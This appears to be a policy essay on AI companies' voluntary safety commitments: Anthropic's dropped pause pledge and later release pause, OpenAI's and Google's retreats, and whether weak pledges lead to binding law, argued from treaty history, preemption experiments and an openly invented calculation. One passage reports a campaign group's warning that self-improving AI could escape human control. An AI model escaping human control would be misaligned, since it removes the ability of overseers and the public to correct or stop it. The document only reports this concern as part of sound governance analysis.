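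Mowshowitz concludes that nobody should now treat Anthropic's new "commitments" as more than statements of intent. Chris Painter of METR liked the emphasis on public risk reports, but feared that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

### The November statement and the pause on releases

The dispute returned when Anthropic sold shares to the public. On 18 November 2026, the day before trading began, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that can improve itself, even though the company warns that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges".

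According to Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, the organisers had in mind the pledge to pause. It is unfair to say that Anthropic changed this pledge "quietly", since it announced the change and defended it at length. The word better describes some smaller changes, such as the unexplained removal of nuclear and cyber risks from the policy.

The organisers also accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. The evidence on this is mixed. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) found that a leaked bill the company had drafted was stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others, but it would have overridden so much state law that he was unsure it was better than no bill.

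The signatories included Nobel laureates, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, campaigners for a halt to AI development, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. People who disagree about whether AI should slow down can't all have signed for the same reason, so the count is weak evidence of how many wanted the old commitment back. The statement had no obvious effect on investors. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86*, the Center's own newsletter, that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion, the most any company has raised in a first sale of shares.

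On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which bears on the same charges. He still argues that pausing AI development is neither possible nor desirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. He adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". But he now thinks that developers need to slow down, and he proposes laws to limit how quickly AI may be used to improve AI. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

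In the same essay he announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, CNN). This came nine months after the company dropped its commitment to pause.

This is less than the old policy promised, because that policy covered training as well as release. A company that pauses release but keeps developing models and using them internally gives up sales, but not necessarily its technical lead. The pause is also voluntary, and Amodei only hopes to formalise such steps over time. On 2 December Anthropic still listed the July version of the RSP as current.

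Even so, the pause is evidence against the prediction that Anthropic would never hold back a product once it was free to sell it. Mowshowitz promised in April to publicly admit he was wrong if the company ever paused for an extended period at real cost to itself. The pause is only days old, so it doesn't yet meet his condition.

### OpenAI's exception and Google's pledge

OpenAI had allowed for a similar retreat ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. In April 2025 it revised its Preparedness Framework to add that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

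These conditions could have been looser, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Such an exception can also spread. Suppose one company releases a poorly protected model and a second relaxes its safeguards in response. A third can then cite both to justify relaxing its own. Even if each stays slightly more careful than the company it is reacting to, all of them will end up less careful than they were.

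OpenAI interrupted work on Astra under the same framework in August 2026, so the exception didn't make the whole framework ceremonial. But the exception makes it harder to predict what OpenAI would do if a competitor had already released a model like Astra.

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. That June it published AI principles that listed things it would not build, including weapons and any surveillance tools that violated international norms.

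Some evidence suggests that the pledge then affected a decision. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles, and also that it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required. Either reason might have been enough by itself, so the episode only partly meets the test for a binding rule.

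In December 2022 Google won a share of the Pentagon cloud contract that replaced JEDI. The company had become more comfortable with military customers, though the contract did not necessarily breach its AI principles, since an army can use cloud computing for payroll. The employees whose protests had led Google to adopt those principles in 2018 had also lost influence. In April 2024 Google dismissed dozens of staff after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

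In February 2025 Google removed its list of things it would not build. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a colleague, justified the change by saying that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. The company now promises to weigh benefits against risks and to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. An employee who could have objected in 2018 that a project was a weapon would now have to argue that its risks outweigh its benefits, which is a much easier argument for management to win.

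### Whether a withdrawn rule was only for show

When a company withdraws a rule, that may be a sign that it meant the rule, though cynics tend to conclude the opposite. A ceremonial rule takes almost no effort to keep, and repealing one brings bad headlines, so a company will bother to repeal only the rules that get in its way.

Both arguments depend on how often companies repeal each kind of rule. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all safety rules bind and half are for show, and that companies repeal 30% of the binding rules but only 10% of the others. Three-quarters of the repealed rules would then have been binding. That share would be lower if companies had other reasons to drop rules that are for show. The American banks left the Equator Principles when membership became a political liability, and they might have done so even if the principles had never affected a loan. A new law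 can also give companies a reason to drop a rule that is for show, because they may be sued for breaking it. California's law on AI safety frameworks had been in force for eight weeks when Anthropic rewrote its policy, although the company doesn't give the law as a reason.

Neither argument allows for the possibility that a company repeals a rule because it expects the rule to stop it from doing something soon, even though the rule has never done so.

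The most useful evidence for separating these explanations is what the company does afterwards. If the rule was holding it back, it should start doing things it used to avoid, such as bidding for contracts it would have turned down or releasing models with weaker safeguards. If the rule was for show, its behaviour should change little. Records of decisions made under the rule would also help, because they could show whether the rule affected what the company did.

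Internal arguments for the repeal would also help show whether the rule had begun to bind. Managers who say that the rule will block a particular product next year are treating it as real, while managers who want to avoid bad publicity may not be. The last kind of evidence is how hard the repeal was, since a rule that everyone ignores would not take a year of meetings to remove.

Anthropic's commitment to pause appears to have been more than ceremonial. According to Karnofsky, it distorted planning and put pressure on the people assessing risk, and removing it took about a year of effort. He wanted it gone, so he had a reason to emphasise its burdens, but Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic staff were discussing something like the new policy as early as January 2025. The company's leaders had reason to expect that the rule would soon constrain the company.

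The rule might still have failed. Karnofsky believes that no frontier developer would pause for long because of such a policy, and writers at GovAI doubted that Anthropic would. The commitment seems to have influenced preparations for deciding whether to pause, but it probably would not have determined the decision itself. By contrast, Anthropic built the safeguards against chemical and biological weapons under the old policy and kept them under the new one.

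Anthropic's conduct since February is harder to interpret. It has not admitted releasing a model that the old rule would have blocked, but that rule left the later safeguards undefined, so nobody can say exactly what it would have blocked. The pause on releases suggests that some of the caution never depended on the commitment. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the Financial Times reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of the RSP. If so, the weakened policy still has some effect.

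The end of the pause may be more informative than its beginning. Anthropic will have shown that it can restrain itself without a binding rule if it resumes releases once it finishes security work that it described in advance. But if it resumes the week after a competitor launches a better model, the critics who wanted a firm commitment will have a strong case.

The most useful evidence about Google would be which military projects it turned down between 2018 and 2025, and whether it has accepted similar ones since. Google has these records, but outsiders can see only some of the contracts it wins and not those it decided not to bid on.

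## Accepting weak commitments now in the hope of enforcing them later

Anthropic could drop its commitment to pause because no law required it. Some of the people who designed such commitments in 2023 never expected them to keep AI safe on their own. They hoped companies would adopt them voluntarily and governments would later make them compulsory.

This strategy depends on four premises:

1. Companies will accept weak commitments now, and nobody can get strong ones.
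2. Political support for strong rules may grow, perhaps after an accident.
3. When it does, governments will find it easier to strengthen an existing text than to start from nothing.
4. The weak text doesn't make that support less likely to appear.

The fourth is the easiest to overlook. If companies' promises persuade voters and officials that the problem is in hand, they may prevent the law they were supposed to prepare for. This effect is called *preemption*. (American lawyers also use the word for a federal law that overrides state laws, which is a different thing.)

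### Who argued for it and who objected

When Holden Karnofsky worked on the first proposals with METR in 2023, one of his aims was to try out practices that governments might later require. He hoped regulators would treat the voluntary practices as a minimum if support for regulation was strong, but those practices might be the best anyone could get if support was weak.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who founded the organisation from which METR grew, made a similar case that October. He thought voluntary policies made effective regulation more likely, and wrote that he would have significant reservations if he believed the opposite. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic called the policies "pauses done right" because they specified what would trigger a pause and what would end it. He wanted governments to enforce them eventually.

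Siméon Campos, who founded SaferAI, replied in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023) that the policies fell well short of normal practice in other dangerous industries and could mislead governments about how well companies were controlling the risks. Another critic feared that governments would copy the wrong burden of proof from the policies and let a company continue until somebody showed that its model was dangerous. Someone who partly shared this worry answered that developers might have to build a more capable model to get evidence that it was safe. Oliver Habryka doubted that the first version of Anthropic's policy would ever stop the company, since Anthropic could complete the listed security measures and carry on.

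In February 2026 Karnofsky judged that the strategy had partly worked, because much of the most promising regulation that had passed or nearly passed required companies to have a policy of this kind. But he didn't think any government had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause, and he was disappointed by how little interest there was in regulation he would consider sufficient. He now puts more hope in getting companies to adopt measures that don't slow them down, because lawmakers care a lot about whether a rule is feasible.

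The others have mostly moved on to different work. Christiano joined the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024. Campos's organisation later scored the frameworks he had criticised and gave them low marks. Habryka now agrees that Anthropic was right to drop its commitment to pause.

### Whether strong rules were out of reach

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to stop training their most powerful models for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading developer stopped, so the leading developers were plainly unwilling to pause voluntarily.

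Binding rules were more attainable than that suggests. In December 2023 the European Union agreed on its AI Act, which included legal duties for developers of the most capable models. In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it covered models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them.

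OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, even though three months before it passed they had promised at a summit in Seoul not to release models whose risks they couldn't keep within limits. The three companies had other objections to the bill, but supporters of weak commitments still can't count on signatories to back a law with similar content later.

Political support has fallen as well as risen. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the US vice president, JD Vance, told delegates that he had not come to talk about AI safety. By September 2026, leaders from more than twenty countries had called for stronger human supervision of the most advanced systems, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. The second premise therefore looks reasonable, but a strategy that relies on it also needs the text to survive the years when political interest is low.

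### What happened to weak treaties

International law has a longer record of governments making commitments they may not intend to keep. In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui compared governments' ratification of United Nations human rights treaties with a five-point measure of repression, covering killings, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment. Their data ran from 1976 to 1999. Ratification alone didn't improve conduct, and repression was sometimes worse afterwards. They concluded that governments often ratified for show. But countries with more ties to international campaign groups treated their people better, and Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui think the treaties helped by making it legitimate to demand human rights.

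Beth Simmons was more optimistic in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009). She studied several treaties separately and tried to account for governments choosing which ones to ratify, partly by using factors that affect ratification but probably not later conduct, such as how hard a country's constitution makes it to approve a treaty. She found improvements mainly in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable dictatorships. People there had reasons to use a treaty and some chance of getting a judge or legislator to listen. Treaties added little in stable democracies, and nobody could safely invoke them in harsh dictatorships.

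Part of the disagreement may come from the data. Christopher Fariss pointed out in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014) that monitoring groups have looked harder for abuses over the decades and count more kinds of them, so a government could improve and still get the same score. After he adjusted for this, countries that had ratified the convention against torture had better records on average, not worse, though this doesn't establish that the treaty caused the difference.

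These studies mostly test whether a weak text can come to affect conduct. The third premise also requires that governments later strengthen the text. The best example is the strengthening of the agreements to protect the ozone layer.

In 1985, governments meeting in Vienna couldn't agree on limits for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in fridges and spray cans that were damaging the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention therefore required research, exchange of information and regular meetings, but no cuts. A separate resolution called for further talks aimed at agreeing binding controls by 1987.

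Two months later British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987, on schedule, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. It also required scientific reviews at least every four years, and let a two-thirds majority deepen the cuts for everyone without a new treaty. In 1990 the parties decided to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 industrialised countries moved the deadline forward to 1996.

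This is what supporters of weak commitments hope for. But circumstances favoured the ozone negotiators. A handful of companies made most CFCs, substitutes were on the way, and DuPont, the largest producer, came to support international limits. Governments tried the same approach to climate change, with a framework convention in 1992 and binding targets in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol. The United States never ratified the protocol, and the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 50% higher than in 1992.

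Like CFCs, AI has few leading producers, but an AI company told to stop building its best model is like a fossil fuel company in having nothing equally profitable to sell instead. The ozone case shows that a weak text can save time once support arrives, because the meetings, definitions and draft already exist. But the text can't make a rule cheap enough for governments to want it, as the climate case shows.

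### Evidence for preemption

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested the fourth premise directly, in survey experiments about environmental rules rather than AI. The participants were voters, activists and government officials, and the activists included 2,374 supporters of the Audubon Society, an American bird conservation group.

One question was whether the government should ban plastic containers for packaged food and drink. Some people then answered again, imagining that all manufacturers had voluntarily raised the recycled content of their containers to at least 30%. For others, the figure was 70%. Everyone also considered a case in which only half the manufacturers took part. Malhotra and colleagues' *Supporting Information* (2018) gives similar wording for tuna fishing, fuel efficiency, genetically modified food, insecticides and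 wind turbines.

Modest voluntary action made all three groups less keen on strict laws. The researchers then used the answers to simulate political contests between supporters and opponents of regulation. Malhotra (2019) summarises the results:

| What the industry does | Share of simulations in which supporters of regulation prevail |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 68% |
| All companies take modest steps | 16% |
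| All companies take ambitious steps | 4% |

The figure fell only slightly when only half the companies took part, so the number of companies mattered more than how much they did. This is a problem for campaigners, who usually treat another signature as progress. Persuading the last few companies to sign a vague text may do more to prevent a law than to improve the companies' conduct.

The experiment probably overstates the danger for AI. Respondents had to suppose that companies had changed their behaviour, whereas people may doubt a real promise from the day it appears, and an exposed breach could increase demand for a law. Respondents also gave both answers in one survey, whereas real campaigns last for years. Someone who no longer wants to ban plastic containers after companies have cut their waste may simply have decided that a ban is no longer worth the trouble. Malhotra suggests that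 independent bodies should check what companies do and tell the public, which would help people judge whether a law was still necessary.

Egorov and Harstad's *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical economics paper, points to delay as another problem. In its model, the possibility of self-regulation reduces administrative costs but makes everyone wait longer for a settlement. Delay would matter more for AI than for food packaging if models become much more dangerous while lawmakers wait to see how the voluntary policies turn out.

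There is little evidence from AI itself. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Anthropic's Drake Thomas disagree about whether the company's policy made regulation less likely, but neither can observe what legislators would have done without it. The frameworks didn't stop SB 1047 from reaching the governor's desk, and they gave California something to build on afterwards. But the law California did pass largely requires what companies were already doing, as one would also expect if the frameworks had lowered everyone's ambitions.

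### When the people asking expect only a ceremony

All four premises assume that somebody wants the commitment enforced one day. In *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?*, Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen (2024) question this, arguing that policymakers often promote a practice while silently expecting organisations to adopt it only for show. Both sides usually understand this without anyone admitting it.

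Sometimes part of an organisation takes seriously a measure that was meant for show. Ramoglou and colleagues studied a development charity whose head office in Britain introduced a count of "beneficiaries" to reassure donors. To raise the count, the charity's Asian office replaced small experimental projects with copies of existing ones that would add a few thousand people, and avoided campaigning because its benefits were hard to count. It also built more toilets, although there was hardly any evidence that local people became healthier. The director of Asian operations considered it a failure, although he said that "in the books it's a success story".

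Ramoglou and colleagues limit their argument to auditing and accounting and explicitly exclude ethical commitments, so it applies to AI safety only by analogy. Still, a government hosting a summit needs a text for everyone to sign before the summit ends, and may care more about the number of signatures than about the wording. If so, growing public concern won't be enough to get the text enforced, and somebody will also have to replace or overrule the officials who never planned to enforce it. But the charity's experience shows that a rule can bind people even when nobody at headquarters expected it to.

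One practical test is whether the government that asked for a commitment pays anyone to check it when it falls due.

The organisers of the Dumfries House Principles, the newest voluntary text on AI, are at least open about their aims. King Charles invited AI companies to Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026, and confidential discussions followed, according to Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). The principles came out on 4 December. Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic helped to develop them, and they call for humans to remain responsible for the most consequential decisions. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reported that the organisers don't mean the principles to prescribe a system of regulation. Ramoglou and colleagues recommend this sort of openness, but it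 also means that nobody should count them as a first step towards a law.

### An illustrative calculation

Some of the premises favour accepting weak commitments now and others count against it, so putting numbers on them helps. The numbers here are invented and only show how the answer depends on the assumptions.

Suppose a strong rule is worth 100 and that, without a weak text, there is a 40% chance that political support for a strong rule arises. If it does, there is a 50% chance that the rule is adopted. The expected value is 0.4 × 0.5 × 100 = 20.

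With a weak text, some people think the problem is solved, so the chance of support falls to 30%. But if support arises, lawmakers have something to build on, and the chance that a rule follows rises to 70%. The expected value is 0.3 × 0.7 × 100 = 21, plus whatever good the weak text does in the meantime.

The weak text is therefore only slightly better. Ignoring the interim benefit, it breaks even when the chance of support is 20 ÷ 70, or about 28.6%, and does more harm than good if it reduces that chance from 40% to below 28.6%. With an interim benefit of *b*, the break-even chance is (20 − *b*) ÷ 70, so a benefit of 6 would lower it to 20%.

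The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption changed | Value with the weak text, before interim benefit | Interim benefit needed to reach 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21 | None |
| Support has a 20% chance, not 30% | 14 | 6 |
| A rule follows support 60% of the time, not 70% | 18 | 2 |
| The eventual rule copies the weak text and is worth only 80 | 16.8 | 3.2 |
| Support falls as steeply as in Malhotra's simulations with modest steps by all companies | 6.6 | 13.4 |

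The last row assumes that the chance of support falls by the same proportion as the drop from 68% to 16%, which leaves about 9%. Even if a strong rule were certain to follow whenever support arose, the weak text would be worth only 9.4 before any interim benefit. So if preemption is as strong for AI as it was in those simulations, the strategy is worthwhile only if the weak text brings a large immediate benefit, however easy the text is to build on.

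Weak commitments have already brought some benefit. Anthropic's classifiers against weapons misuse and OpenAI's restrictions on Astra both came at least partly from voluntary policies. How much these are worth compared with a strong law is a matter of judgement and depends on how bad the danger is. Someone who thinks voluntary safeguards already prevent most of the harm should be much more willing to accept weak commitments now than someone who thinks only a strong law would prevent it.

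### From Seoul to Paris

Sixteen companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework and to set thresholds beyond which it would consider a risk intolerable, according to the law firm Freshfields. They were to release the details before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The strongest promise was to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards couldn't keep the risks below the thresholds, as The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024) reported.

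The deadline seems to have prompted some companies to publish. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the Emirati company G42 all published frameworks in early February 2025, just before the summit in Paris or as it opened, and xAI published a draft. Some of them might have done so anyway, but the timing makes that seem unlikely. Others ignored the deadline. In 2026, GovAI counted twelve companies with frameworks, well below the number that signed.

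The thresholds were a weaker point because, as Tech Monitor noted at the time, the signatories had not agreed on a common, precise definition. A company can keep the promise by setting its own threshold high. Anthropic signed at Seoul and then, in February 2026, dropped its own commitment to pause, which is hard to reconcile with the spirit of the text. But a breach would be difficult to prove, and the text made nobody responsible for proving one.

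On 9 November 2026 a group of governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which lists the Seoul commitments among the work it builds on. The table compares what companies promised at Seoul with the law and the Paris Call.

| Promise at Seoul | In law by December 2026 | In the Paris Call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a safety framework | Required in California, and in New York from January 2027; EU developers can use one to show that they meet their duties | A plan for a common framework, building on existing ones |
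| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Developers largely choose their own | No shared limits |
| Don't develop or deploy a model above them | In California, only if the developer's own framework promises it; in the EU, through a general duty to reduce risk | Not repeated |
| Be open about how the company keeps its promises | Some public reports, others only to officials | Disclose models' abilities, limitations and known risks |

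Lawmakers therefore adopted the easiest part of the Seoul text, the duty to publish, but made much less use of the part that could stop a release. New York, for example, dropped a ban on risky releases from its RAISE Act. This supports the third premise only for rules that companies already find tolerable.

The full text of the Paris Call, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), contains one promise firmer than most. Developers commit to having ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. This is useful because a company can't pause a model it can't turn off. But the Paris Call requires only that companies be able to stop, whereas at Seoul they promised to stop in certain circumstances.

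The commitment on outside testing has more qualifications. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and consistently with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that currently allows no outside testing could argue that it is complying. The signatories also recognise the value of sharing information about incidents and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help.

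Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks means of enforcement. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Their absence weakens the Paris Call as a safeguard, but if Malhotra and colleagues are right, it also makes preemption less likely, because people can see that much of the industry hasn't joined.

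SaferAI endorsed it, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). This is consistent with Campos's criticism in 2023, since one can believe that company policies fall short and still support a text that commits governments as well as companies. The signatories also undertake to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so companies will find it awkward to complain if those authorities later adopt strict ones.

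### What makes a weak text easier to enforce later

Setting a deadline matters more than it may seem to. The Vienna negotiators aimed for binding controls by 1987 and got them that year, and several companies met the Seoul deadline with days to spare. The Paris Call has no comparable deadline, so a developer can take years to act without missing one.

Definitions are harder to get, because companies object to them most. It may be enough to start with definitions that carry no restrictions. The Vienna Convention listed chemicals scientists suspected of affecting the ozone layer, including CFCs, without restricting any of them. Governments could likewise agree what counts as a serious AI incident, or as a model that significantly helps someone make a biological weapon, before agreeing what a company must do about either.

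Reporting duties give later lawmakers facts to work with. They also reduce preemption, because the public can see whether companies are keeping their promises. The signatories of the Paris Call agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. This may become the Call's most useful provision if someone defines the format. Reports are more useful when people can easily notice that one is missing, so the text should specify who must publish what, and how often.

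A review clause puts stronger rules on the agenda even when political interest is low. At Montreal, governments agreed when they would look at the science again and how large a majority they would need to tighten the limits. A clause that merely invites companies to update their own policies also lets them weaken those policies. A better clause for AI would let companies strengthen a commitment at any time but require them to defend any weakening at a public meeting before making it.

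It would also help if the text included a statement that the commitments are no substitute for legislation. A company could still cite its signature when lobbying against a bill, but the bill's supporters could quote that statement in reply.

Governments could still add some of this to the Paris Call. The Canadian version, from the day of the signing, describes the declaration as open to new endorsements. The copy on the Dutch government's website the next day also lists Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It adds "verification" to the matters on which the signatories want immediate results, but doesn't specify who would verify what, or by when.
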